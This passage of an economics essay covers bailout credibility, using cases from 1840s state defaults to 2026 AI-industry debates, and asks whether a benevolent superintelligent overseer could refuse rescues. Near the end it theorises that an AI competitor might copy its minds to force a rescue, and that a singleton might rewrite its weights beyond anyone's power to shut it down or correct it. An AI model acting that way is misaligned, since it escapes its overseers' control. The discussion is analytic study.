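Case histories can show step by step how a rescuer decides when one large debtor is days from running out of money, as well as what the rescuer had promised beforehand and what other debtors concluded afterwards. Studies of hundreds of banks or municipalities reveal little about how rescuers make that decision.

### American states in the 1840s

In 1790 Congress took over the states' debts from the War of Independence, which gave later lenders a precedent for a federal rescue. In the 1820s and 1830s the states borrowed heavily to build canals and railways and to set up banks, many of them hoping to repeat the success of New York's Erie Canal. By 1841 they owed about $200 million, much of it to investors in Britain and the Netherlands. The London bank Barings had suggested in 1839 that lending on this scale would need a broader guarantee than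 a single state could offer.

A long depression then cut the states' revenues, and between 1841 and 1843 eight states and the Territory of Florida defaulted. Supporters of a rescue in the House of Representatives proposed issuing $200 million of federal bonds and sharing the proceeds among the states, at a time when the federal government's revenue was about $20 million a year. Congress rejected the proposal.

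The refusal hurt the federal government too. It had not missed a payment, but European bankers refused to lend to it in 1842. Congress still refused to rescue the states. Eighteen of the 26 states were paying their debts, and some had borrowed very little, so their taxpayers would have been paying for other states' canals. Many of the bondholders who lost money were foreigners, who could not vote. One of them, the English clergyman Sydney Smith, petitioned Congress about his Pennsylvania bonds and got no help.

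Most of the defaulting states raised taxes and resumed payment within a few years, although Mississippi and Florida never repaid some of their bonds. States also began writing limits on borrowing into their constitutions. New York's constitution of 1846, for example, required any large new debt to have the voters' approval and a dedicated tax to repay it within 18 years. Nearly all states now have balanced-budget rules, which grew out of limits like these.

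This looks like the incentive effect the models predict, since states that could not expect help restricted their own borrowing. But New York had not defaulted, and voters who had just paid higher taxes had reason to restrain their legislators whatever Congress did. Some of the borrowing moved to cities and counties, many of which defaulted in the 1870s. Several southern states defaulted after the Civil War, and Arkansas did in 1933. The refusal made lenders bear their own losses, but it did not end reckless borrowing.

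### New York City in 1975

For years New York City had covered part of its running costs with short-term loans, which it repaid by taking out new ones. In the spring of 1975 the banks stopped selling its notes. New York State intervened first, creating a corporation that borrowed on the city's behalf and a control board with power over the city's budget. The city dismissed thousands of workers, and the subway fare rose from 35 to 50 cents.

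On 17 October the city came within hours of default before the teachers' pension fund agreed to buy $150 million of bonds. President Gerald Ford promised on 29 October to veto any federal bailout meant to prevent a default, and the next day's *Daily News* carried the headline "Ford to City: Drop Dead".

Ford changed course within a month. By then the state had agreed to new taxes, the pension funds had promised to lend more, and a state law had made many noteholders wait for their money. Congress allowed the Treasury to lend the city up to $2.3 billion a year until mid-1978. The city had to repay each loan by the end of its financial year, with interest one percentage point above what the Treasury itself paid, and it always did. Congress added guarantees for longer-term bonds in 1978, and the city balanced its budget in 1981.

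Ford may have broken a promise, or he may have been bargaining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city needs 10 to avoid default, and that a default would cost the federal government 6 and the others (the state, the unions and the lenders) 8. If the others are sure that Washington will pay 6, they need to offer only 4. If Washington seems ready to let the city default, they will offer almost 8, and Washington pays little more than 2. The city is rescued either way, but the refusal shifts almost 4 of the bill from Washington to the others.

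In New York, the burden often fell on people who had not run up the debts. City workers lost their jobs, and the City University began to charge tuition in 1976, while Mayor Abraham Beame stayed in office until the voters replaced him in 1977. The terms of the rescue, like those of the later Swedish grants, required cuts before the money came.

Cleveland received no federal rescue when it defaulted in December 1978. About a year later, Chrysler, a much larger employer, obtained federal loan guarantees on condition that its workers and lenders made concessions. Other debtors could infer that federal help was apparently available only to large debtors, and on harsh terms. Size mattered partly because a large debtor's default would hurt others. Banks across the country held New York's notes, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that a default by the city would have consequences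 abroad.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG in September 2008

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Lehman Brothers was larger than Bear Stearns, so its creditors had some reason to expect similar treatment. But on the weekend of 13–14 September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of the big Wall Street firms that there would be no public money for Lehman. A sale to the British bank Barclays fell through, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September with $639 billion of assets.

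On Tuesday a money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar investors had paid for each. Investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds. That evening the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover banks' losses on huge amounts of mortgage debt. In return the government took almost 80 per cent of the company. By Friday the Treasury was guaranteeing money market funds, and in early October Congress approved $700 billion for the financial system.

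Officials later said that the Federal Reserve could lend only against adequate security, which AIG had and Lehman lacked. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), the economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman did have enough security and that officials refused to lend for political reasons. If the officials are right, the refusal held because of a legal limit, but if Ball is right, they could have lent to Lehman, chose not to, and gave up that stance about two days later when they rescued AIG.

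They had also learned between the two decisions that the financial system was probably more fragile than they had thought. Suppose that a rescue costs 10, including the bad example it sets, and that a collapse costs bystanders 40 if the system is fragile and nothing if it is sturdy. A rescuer who puts the chance of fragility at 20 per cent expects a collapse to cost 8, and refuses. If the collapse then causes panic and the rescuer raises that chance to 80 per cent, the expected cost of the next collapse is 32, and the rescuer pays. The panic after the first refusal makes a second refusal look reckless. Refusing a rescue is therefore a poor way to build a reputation for toughness when nobody knows how far a failure will spread.

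AIG's chief executive lost his job and its shareholders lost most of their stake, but the banks that had bought protection from it received full payment. The government eventually made a profit of about $23 billion on AIG, but the rescue could still have encouraged moral hazard, because other firms may take more risks in the hope of being rescued too.

In 2010 Congress tried to prevent further bailouts by requiring the Federal Reserve to make its emergency loans through programmes open to many borrowers, and barring it from using them to save a single insolvent firm. It also created a separate legal procedure for regulators to wind up a large financial company. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its shareholders lost their investment. But regulators used an exception for risks to the whole system to protect every depositor, including those with far more than the insured maximum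 of $250,000, which gave depositors at the next troubled bank reason to expect the same protection.

### Europe's "one time, last time" rule

Under EU law, a government needs the European Commission's approval to rescue a firm with state aid that distorts competition. The Commission's 2014 guidelines, which it has extended more than once, cover failing firms outside the financial sector. They allow a government to offer a loan or guarantee for up to six months. After that, the firm must repay the money, close, or present a plan to become viable. A large firm normally has to cover at least half the cost of that plan from sources other than state aid.

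A firm that has received such aid cannot receive it again for ten years. The period starts when the government grants the aid, when the restructuring ends or when the firm abandons its plan, whichever is latest. The limit does not apply in exceptional and unforeseeable circumstances that are not the firm's fault.

Some firms have closed under the rule even though their governments wanted to keep them. Cyprus Airways received restructuring aid in 2007 and more public money a few years later. In January 2015 the Commission ordered it to repay over €65 million, and the airline stopped flying that day. The Commission could be stricter than Cyprus because it also had to consider airlines in other countries, which lose business to a subsidised rival. A minister who doubted that the airline was worth saving could also blame Brussels for the closure.

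Governments can still get round the rule. In 2021 the Commission decided that Italy's €900 million in loans to the airline Alitalia were illegal. By then Italy had set up a new state-owned airline, ITA, which took over part of Alitalia's business. The Commission accepted that ITA was a different company, so ITA did not have to repay the loans. Much of Alitalia's activity continued with public money, although with a smaller fleet and fewer staff.

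The Commission relaxed its state aid rules in 2020, within weeks of the pandemic grounding nearly every airline, and Germany put €6 billion into Lufthansa. The airlines had not caused the pandemic, so this aid rewarded carelessness less than rescuing one badly run airline would have. But it showed that the outside authority, like the rescuer, is reluctant to let firms fail when enough of them are in trouble at once.

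### Why some refusals held

A refusal to rescue a debtor is hardest to believe when the debtor is large relative to the economy but the rescuer can afford to save it. AIG was small enough for the Federal Reserve to save, but large enough that its failure would have done enormous damage. The states' debts were ten times yearly federal revenue, so a refusal to rescue them was easy to believe.

Each extra claimant also made giving in more expensive. A Congress that paid for eight states could expect requests from the others, and a president who helped New York had other cities to think about. But when many organisations fail at once, as in 2020, refusing does more damage too.

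Where the losses fell seems to have mattered more than the other factors. When Congress refused to rescue indebted states in the 1840s, it could leave the losses with foreign bondholders. In 2008, losses were spreading to ordinary Americans' savings within a day of Lehman's bankruptcy. An outside constraint helped make refusal possible in Cyprus, but Congress had refused without one.

These cases are few and have many possible explanations, and historians chose them because they were dramatic. Refusals that cause no crisis attract little attention. US regulators closed more than 450 banks between 2008 and 2012, for example, and most of those closures are little known. A successful refusal is supposed to make firms avoid risks because they expect no help, and those decisions leave even less of a record. A list of famous cases therefore probably makes refusal look rarer and more damaging than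 it is.

### Does the US government stand behind AI developers?

No leading American AI developer had become insolvent by early December 2026, so nobody knows whether the government would rescue one. The public argument began on 5 November 2025. Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested at a conference that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* that Friar retracted the remark almost at once and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure.

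A guarantee agreed in advance differs from a rescue because the government can charge for it. Suppose a lender puts 100 into a data centre that has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and would recover 50 if it failed. Ignoring ordinary interest, the lender must charge a premium of 12.5 per cent to break even. If the government guarantees the full 100, the lender needs no premium, but taxpayers lose 10 on average, which a fee of 10 would cover.

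Suppose the government has made no promise, but the lender thinks there is an even chance that it would step in. The lender then asks for only 6.25 per cent, and taxpayers carry an expected loss of 5 without being paid a fee. An official denial removes this hidden subsidy only if lenders believe it.

David Sacks, then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, said that there would be no federal bailout and that if one company failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware (2025) that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Unnamed officials said a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argued that technology companies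 are unlike banks and that failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in half a year and had already asked for loan guarantees, grants and a wider tax credit. She suspected that the company was deliberately becoming so entangled with the economy that the government would have to step in. Her evidence is mixed. A tax credit for anyone who builds a data centre does not depend on making losses, so by itself it does not soften a budget constraint. Loan guarantees come closer to doing so, since they pay out only after a failure.

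Sacks's later remarks show why investors might doubt the denials. He said that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession and that the country could not risk going backwards. Asianet Newsable reported that when people took this as support for a bailout, he replied that he still opposed one. The two positions are compatible, since one failed developer may be easy to replace even though a whole industry is not. But companies that borrow from the same lenders to bet on the same technology may well fail together, and a promise not to rescue any single company would then be of little use. By May 2026 Sacks, who had left his post in March, was comparing stopping AI progress to halting the US economy, according to Fortune (2026).

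#### Public stakes

Discussion in 2026 turned to making the government a part-owner of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50 per cent public ownership, and Trump spoke of a partnership that might pay dividends to Americans (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Altman then suggested government stakes of 5 per cent in the leading companies, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

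Shares would answer part of Warren's complaint, because the public would gain from success as well as pay for failure. They would also make it harder to refuse a rescue, because an owner has an investment to protect. If every household received an AI dividend, letting a developer fail would cut a payment that voters had come to expect. Sacks had a different objection, that a government in control of AI could use it for surveillance and censorship.

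#### Promises to refuse

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He was talking about who pays for harm caused by AI, but a developer that has to pay for such harm is more likely to go bankrupt, so refusing to shield developers could make the government decide sooner whether to rescue one. In October he also dismissed fears that the AI boom posed a risk to the whole economy (Ruberry 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*).

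House Democrats sought a formal commitment against bailouts in a resolution drafted by Casar (2026). It opposes any federal rescue of insolvent AI firms, or of financial firms that run into trouble because of their exposure to AI. It calls instead for ordinary bankruptcy, penalties for reckless executives, and support for the people harmed. The resolution thus separates protecting people from protecting firms, and including lenders closes an obvious way around the refusal. Its weakness is that it is nonbinding, as *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports. Even a law could be changed by a Congress facing a crisis, much as the Congress of 2008 passed a bailout it disliked.

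#### Nvidia in November 2026

When Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, got into trouble, investors could judge the government by its actions as well as its statements. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his personal relationships raised security concerns. The sector lost $500 billion in value in six days, according to *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026). Nvidia's chair said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump and other senior officials then lobbied the directors, who reinstated him on 23 November, and the shares rose by 34 per cent that day.

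Gioino (2026) reported in *'Totally involved'* that Trump said the fall in the market had "probably" influenced him, though less than the long term. Trump also said he had assured the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible breaches of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*. The same article reports 49 federal investments in companies since January 2025, worth $30.8 billion.

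Critics called this the first government bailout of the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). The term is too strong, since Nvidia was not insolvent and received no public money. But waiving a penalty is a favour, like forgiving a tax, and the president offered it to a company whose shares had fallen sharply. An investor could reasonably conclude that this administration would be reluctant to let a leading AI company collapse. On the day of the reinstatement, Senator Adam Schiff warned that investors might already be assuming a rescue like 2008's, and urged Congress to rule one out.

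How hard a refusal would be depends largely on where the losses would fall. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, uses the standard estimate that people spend about 2 cents less for each dollar they lose on shares. A $10 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP, which would probably not push a healthy economy into recession. Losses on housing, which made up half the fall in wealth in 2008, reduce spending by two or three times as much per dollar. Bivens had also not seen financing as fragile as the housing bubble's. Schiff thinks the financing is the danger, because banks, insurers and pension funds are lending to the industry through structures that obscure who bears the risk. If Bivens is right, the government could let shareholders take their losses, as it did with most technology companies after 2000. If Schiff is right,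 officials may not know who would be hurt until a developer has failed. Paulson was in that position on the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy.

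## Whether a superintelligent overseer could let its competitors fail

No superintelligent overseer exists, so any answer must extrapolate from ministries, banks and parents. No published work appears to apply Kornai's theory directly to such an overseer. Writers on AI and on world government have discussed parts of the problem, and economists are debating whether AI could replace markets, but neither group has written much about rescue.

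### What others have proposed

The singleton that Bostrom describes could leave its inhabitants largely alone and might contain many independent agents with their own goals. A superintelligent machine in this role could go almost unnoticed in daily life while it enforced a few background conditions, such as security. Bostrom also warns against assuming that it would be as rigid or unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy. A singleton that provided only security would have no policy of rescuing failing competitors, but an overseer that cares about everyone has reason to do more.

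Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came closer to the problem in his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. He thinks help from a much stronger agent can do harm by being so thorough that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, or by seeming so reliable that they stop using their own strength.

In one of the essay's examples, an AI wants someone to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that they will earn $999,750, so it gives them $250. The gift is tiny, but if the AI would have made up any shortfall, the person's work made no difference to the result. An AI that gave everyone $1,000,000 would help far more and interfere less, because every dollar they earned would be an extra dollar. In Kornai's terms, the first AI creates a soft budget constraint, while the second pays a fixed grant. The grant keeps its advantage only if the AI never tops it up. If someone gambled the money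 away, the AI would have to decide whether to pay again.

Yudkowsky's tentative answer is a world with better rules and no "meddling gods". People know that gravity makes no exceptions, so they learn how it works and use it instead of praying to it to spare their aeroplanes. Yudkowsky compares this with legal precedent, which lets people plan because they know how courts will decide. The essay treats building an AI that respects such limits as a matter of good design, and does not explain why a caring AI would stick to the rules when somebody was about to be ruined.

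The economist Robin Hanson worries that the overseer itself might decay. *Will World Government Rot?* points out that organisms, firms, large software systems and empires tend to decay, while biospheres and industries with many firms keep innovating. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would belong to. One difference is that biospheres and open industries renew themselves as new members replace those that die. An overseer that kept every competitor alive would lose this renewal. These are analogies, though, and a superintelligence might be able to repair itself in ways an empire cannot.

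Hanson also worries about a world government that works well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he warns of one that pleases its residents and stops rivals from emerging while its culture drifts comfortably towards extinction. *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that weak government may be a big reason why there was so much competition in the past, because a place with stronger government can function without competition. Hanson adds that strong government could reverse a culture's decline if it had the right goals.

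*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. If it is patient, it takes only part of what people produce, even without rivals, because it wants them to keep producing. Such a ruler would find it easier than a benevolent overseer to close a failing firm. In the earlier example, the lender that counted only money liquidated the poor project, while the benevolent rescuer paid to save it.

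### The argument in three premises

The case against competition under a benevolent overseer rests on three premises:

1. Rivalry makes competitors try harder only if losing costs them something.
2. Once a competitor has lost, an overseer that cares about everyone prefers to rescue it.
3. Competitors foresee the rescue.

If all three are true, rivalry will not make anyone try harder, and if the overseer actually rescues every loser, rivalry will not weed out weaker competitors either.

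Parents and ministries can face the same problem. A superintelligence would have more to give than they do, know more about the competitors it oversees, and perhaps be able to rewrite itself. It would also have no equal that could make it keep its commitments.

### Whether losing has to cost anything

Some competitors may not need the threat of loss to make an effort. In laboratory experiments, people often kept trying when they were sure of help, at least for a while. The threat may also fail to motivate AI competitors. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that incentives remedy poor motivation, whereas an AI agent that does harm often lacks competence. Performance pay means little to an agent without self-interest, and giving it self-interest could make its goals conflict more with those of its users. If competitors were like this, closing the worst of them would free resources for better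 ones but would not make the rest try harder.

Competitors can also fear losing their rank rather than going out of business, as European football clubs and Chinese carmakers do. Rank is an especially useful incentive under a generous overseer, because however much money the overseer gives out, one competitor in a league of ten must still finish last.

A caring overseer could still weaken the contest by no longer publishing the rankings, or by setting up so many contests that everybody came first in something. It would have some reason to do so, because people at the bottom may be miserable and much of rivals' effort to overtake each other cancels out. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines superintelligences that rule "like benevolent gods". They might remove inequalities at once, or let wealthy people enjoy their relative status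 for a generation or two, in which case rank would last only as long as the overseer tolerated it.

An overseer that could see effort directly would need much smaller penalties. In an earlier example, the overseer holds 40, and a competitor earns 20 without much effort or 40 with it. Both value money by its logarithm, effort lowers the competitor's utility by 0.35, and the overseer cares equally about both. If the overseer always evens out their money, the competitor slacks and each ends up with 30. Now suppose that the overseer gives a slacker 8 instead of 10, so that the slacker ends up with 28 and the overseer with 32. The competitor then compares

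$$\ln 40-0.35\approx 3.339 \quad\text{with}\quad \ln 28\approx 3.332,$$

and works. If the competitor slacked anyway, carrying out the penalty would lower the two sides' combined utility from 6.802 to 6.798, a loss of less than 0.005. Inducing the effort raises it by 0.225.

The overseer loses little by imposing the penalty because a small change near the best split hardly affects total welfare, although it matters to the person who gets less. In Schaffer's model, the centre knows exactly how lazy the manager has been and pays for the rescue anyway, but it cannot give partial help. If help can be divided, losing has to leave a competitor worse off, but by far less than ceasing to exist would. The overseer would still slightly prefer to forgive a slacker, so it would need some way to commit itself to the penalty, but a weak commitment might be enough.

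If luck also affected earnings, an overseer that saw only results would have to penalise some people who had worked hard. One that saw effort could spare them, but it would then have little need of rivalry as an incentive. Comparing two bakers, for example, is useful when their employer cannot tell whether a bad week was due to laziness or bad flour. Observing everyone's effort would also require constant surveillance, which a benevolent overseer might reject for other reasons.

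### Whether a caring overseer would prefer a rescue

The overseer cares about people, and an organisation matters to it only because of what it does for them. It might therefore close a project and look after everyone who depended on it. In the example of the poor project, suppose that after a closure the manager and everyone else can do just as well elsewhere, at no extra cost:

| | Money, less any second outlay | Benefit to the manager and others | Value after the fact |
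|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Liquidation without protection | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Liquidation with full protection | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The overseer now prefers to close the project, so its refusal is believable without any commitment. The protection does not have to be complete, because closing is better as long as the manager and the others end up with a combined total of more than 0.3.

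This is probably the best reply to the claim that caring leads to rescue. It restores the selection effect, but much less of the incentive effect. A manager who will be equally well off after a failure has no reason to avoid starting a poor project, and each poor project wastes 0.7, because the overseer spends 1 and gets back 0.3. As with insurance for founders, the protection must also be open to people who never started a project. A small loss of income or rank could then be enough to discourage poor projects.

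Human governments have found it hard to help people without also propping up the organisations they work for. Romania paid workers to leave loss-making firms but kept financing the firms. A superintelligence might be much better at finding people new work that suits them. But some of the manager's benefit comes from running this particular project, and someone who has spent twenty years on a theatre company may not accept another job as a replacement.

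#### Competitors that are minds

If a competitor is an AI with its own welfare, closing it could harm or end a mind. The overseer could instead stop the project and give the mind something else to do, or store a copy of the mind and restart it later. Storage might not harm the mind if the restart were certain.

Being able to restart a competitor makes it easier to close, but prolongs the commitment problem. A human firm soon becomes impossible to rescue after it breaks up, because its staff scatter and its knowledge fades. A stored mind can be restarted even a century later, so the overseer would have to keep refusing to restart it for as long as the copy existed.

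A failing competitor could also discourage a caring overseer from closing it by copying its minds, since closure would then harm more of them. Suppose that closing a project saves 0.2 in money but harms each mind in it by 0.01. The overseer would close a project with 10 minds, where the total harm is 0.1, but pay to rescue one with 30, where it is 0.3, so the competitor has a reason to make more copies. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that if every AI had a vote, someone could similarly win elections by making large numbers of loyal AIs. They suggest that the law could limit how fast AIs reproduce, and an overseer might need such a limit here too.

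#### Abundance

Scarce resources make it easier for an ordinary rescuer to refuse, but a superintelligence might be so rich that the cost of a rescue would hardly matter. Suppose each unit of money in the example is worth $v$ units of welfare, where $v$ has been 1 so far. Without protection for the manager and the others, rescue is worth $0.1v+0.5$ and liquidation is worth $0.3v-0.2$. The overseer prefers rescue whenever $v$ is below 3.5, and its preference gets stronger as money becomes less valuable.

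But abundance also makes the mistake less serious. Over its whole life, a rescued project is worth $0.5-0.9v$, which is positive once $v$ falls below about 0.56. The project still loses as much money as before, but the overseer now has so much that the pleasure of running it is worth the expense. A very rich overseer would therefore find it hard to refuse a rescue, but would often have no reason to refuse. Soft budget constraints would do the most harm at intermediate levels of wealth, where rescue is easy but waste still matters.

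Goldstein and Salib doubt that scarcity will end. People may approach the limit of their wants without reaching it, so that they always prefer a little more of one thing to another. The population may also grow as fast as production. Each additional person a benevolent overseer cares about gives it another use for its money, which raises $v$ again.

### Whether the overseer could bind itself

The overseer might bluff, threatening to let its competitors fail and then rescuing them. Yudkowsky observes that this did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve before and during the 2008 crisis. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but Yudkowsky argues that people can reasonably want to steer their own lives, not only believe they do. An overseer that respected this wish would not deceive them, so it would have to mean its threats.

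#### Altering itself

An overseer could rewrite itself to care less about failed competitors, much as a government appoints a strict central banker. A government can overrule its banker, but the overseer's earlier self would no longer exist to overrule the new one, which might not want to change back.

The same overseer also runs everything else, so if it gave people's welfare as little weight as the strict official in the earlier example, it would be dangerous in every other decision. It would have to give welfare less weight only when deciding on rescues, and those decisions are hard to separate from others, since closing a failing hospital is also a decision about its patients.

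*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that commitments made by changing an AI agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have a weakness because the user could shut the agent down. Nobody could shut down a singleton, which makes its commitment stronger but also means that nobody could correct a badly designed change to its weights.

#### Choosing a policy in advance

The overseer could instead keep its values and change how it makes decisions. An ordinary decision-maker looks at the situation it is in and picks the act with the best consequences from then on, as the benevolent rescuer did with the half-finished project. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has an agent choose among policies instead. A policy specifies what to do in every situation that the agent might meet. The agent rates each policy by its average result across all the ways the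 world might be, using the probabilities it held before it found out which situation it was in. It then does whatever the best policy prescribes. In symbols, it chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi),$$

where $w$ is a way the world might be, $P(w)$ is its original probability, and $U(w,\pi)$ is how good that world would be if the agent followed the policy.

The name means that the agent does not update these probabilities when it rates its policies. It still responds to what it sees, because a policy can prescribe rescue after an earthquake and refusal after a foolish investment.

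In a standard example, a selfish traveller is dying in a desert. A driver who is very good at reading intentions offers a lift to town in return for $100 on arrival. An ordinary decision-maker would have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver would leave them behind. An updateless traveller compares the policy of paying, which loses $100, with the policy of not paying, which means dying, and chooses to pay. The driver can tell this and takes the traveller to town, where the traveller pays.

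The overseer is in a similar position, because the benefit of refusing comes from what managers do when they expect a refusal. Suppose, as before, that half of all potential projects are good and worth 1.0, while a poor one is worth −0.4 if rescued and −0.9 if liquidated. A policy of rescue is worth 0.3 per potential project. Let $x$ be the share of managers with poor projects who apply even though the policy is to refuse. Some of them sincerely think that their projects are good, and others don't believe the overseer. The policy of refusal is then worth

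$$0.5\cdot 1.0-0.5\cdot 0.9x=0.5-0.45x,$$

which is better than 0.3 if $x$ is below about 0.44.

If $x$ is 0.2, the policy of refusal is worth 0.41, and an updateless overseer adopts it. The overseer will liquidate one in every ten potential projects, even though rescuing each one would be better by 0.5. It needs no outside enforcement, because it no longer decides each case by what would be best from that point on.

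But if nobody believes the overseer, $x$ is 1 and refusal is worth only 0.05, so under the same theory it should rescue failing competitors. Choosing policies in advance removes the temptation to break a promise, but it doesn't make the promise believable. Competitors must also be able to tell how the overseer makes its decisions. The driver in the desert could read the traveller's intentions, but people have no obvious way to read a superintelligence's, since it could imitate any kind of decision-maker. AI competitors might be able to inspect its program, but humans would have to rely on its record of past closures, or on AI advisers that they trusted not to be working for it.

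#### The harm in a binding rule

With $x$ at 0.2, the policy hurts people, including some who made honest mistakes. It would hurt no one if everyone believed the threat and nobody ever tested it. A superintelligence might be able to tell who was sincere, and would want to forgive them. But managers who expect forgiveness for honest mistakes have less reason to check whether their projects are sound. If the overseer made an exception only for disasters that nobody could have prevented, some well-meaning people would still bear losses that it could easily have covered.

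Human law accepts harm of this kind. A reader's comment under *Free to Optimize* describes a good person who drives negligently and hits a loathsome person who was being careful. The good person has to pay damages, and the comment suggests that judges find this easier to accept if they know their ruling will bind later courts. An overseer that took the same view would have to believe that its rule did enough good in other cases to justify the harm in this one.

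#### A mechanism that does not care

The overseer could also leave closures to a program that cuts off a competitor's funding once its losses pass a limit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* considers software devices such as smart contracts, which carry out an agreement automatically, more promising in the short term than communicating threats or norms to AI agents.

A singleton by definition controls the main features of its domain. If the overseer could not override the program that forbids rescues, it would have given up part of that control. If it could, the program would hold only while the overseer stood to lose more by overriding it than it would gain from the rescues. Suppose the overseer loses 100 units of value by overriding the program and gains 0.5 from each rescue. It would then let 150 competitors fail at once, because rescuing them would gain only 75, but it would rescue 250,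 for a gain of 125. Competitors would therefore have a reason to take the same risks and fail together.

Distance might commit the overseer more firmly to letting settlements fail. If a settlement 20 light years away asked for help, at least 40 years would pass before any arrived. The overseer could not rescue a settlement that was going to fail within ten years, however much it wanted to, unless it had sent supplies in advance. This would make its refusal to help believable, but it would also leave people without help in real emergencies.

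Several devices that make an ordinary rescuer's refusal believable depend on a second power, such as a lender with its own money. An overseer could create one by permanently giving away some of its authority, but it would then no longer be a singleton. Goldstein and Salib prefer to keep power divided from the beginning, through elections, separate branches of government and individual rights. They draw on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite that fears revolution cannot credibly promise to go on sharing its wealth, so it gives poorer people the vote, which is hard to take back. The vote makes the elite's promise to share believable, but a benevolent overseer needs people to believe it will refuse to help, and voters who may need help themselves are unlikely to hold it to that.

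### Whether rivalry would still be needed for discovery

Competitors may also be useful for finding things out. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people who often cannot put it into words. Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, treats competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. If that is right, even an overseer that could motivate everyone perfectly would need some kind of competition.

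#### Knowledge that can travel

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) is the strongest challenge to Hayek's 1945 argument. In its model, two local managers and a headquarters decide how much effort to put into a joint business, such as a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because the knowledge would still be worth something to her if she fell out with headquarters. As long as that knowledge cannot be transferred to anyone else, it is better for her to own the café.

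AI can turn such knowledge into data that headquarters can use. The advantages of coordination may then decide who should own the cafés. Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and $\alpha$ the fraction of that return that she could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

$$\lambda>1+3\alpha.$$

If she could get a fifth of the return by herself, for example, joint direction would have to raise the return by more than 60 per cent. Central ownership can sometimes be better with a smaller increase. The model explains why an owner of everything might run things well, but this condition does not depend on whether headquarters would be willing to close a bad café.

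*The cooperative central planning handshake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence could plan without collecting all the knowledge. Local agents could keep their private information and share only the adjustments a common plan needed, much as phones can help train a shared AI model without uploading their owners' data.

#### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Hayek's defenders reply that this deals only with knowledge that somebody already has. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that better computing cannot replace discovery through competition. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* illustrates the point with the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People wanted a Walkman partly because it existed, so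 no amount of earlier data would have revealed the demand.

This shows that somebody had to experiment, but not that rivals had to, because a single overseer could also test an odd product in a few shops. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that such an overseer could not replace entrepreneurs, because they are "proactive" agents who set new goals, while AI systems and public bodies at best find ways to reach the goals they already have. A superintelligence that set its own goals would seem to fit this definition of an entrepreneur, so the argument depends on showing that no AI could do so. Martinelli's criticism is also directed at plans that abolish property and prices, whereas a benevolent overseer could keep both.

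Other philosophers and economists think Hayek's followers claim too much. Dapprich and Greenwood argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that advances in technology do affect whether planning is feasible and have already changed the debate.

#### Stopping what does not work

This debate comes closest to Kornai on the subject of waste. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, note that markets waste a great deal. About 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They argue that markets still did much better than central planning because unprofitable firms close, so the waste soon stops. An AI planner would need some other way to detect and correct inefficiency. A superintelligence would probably be very good at detecting it, but a caring one might find it as hard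 as Kornai's ministries did to stop a project it knew was failing.

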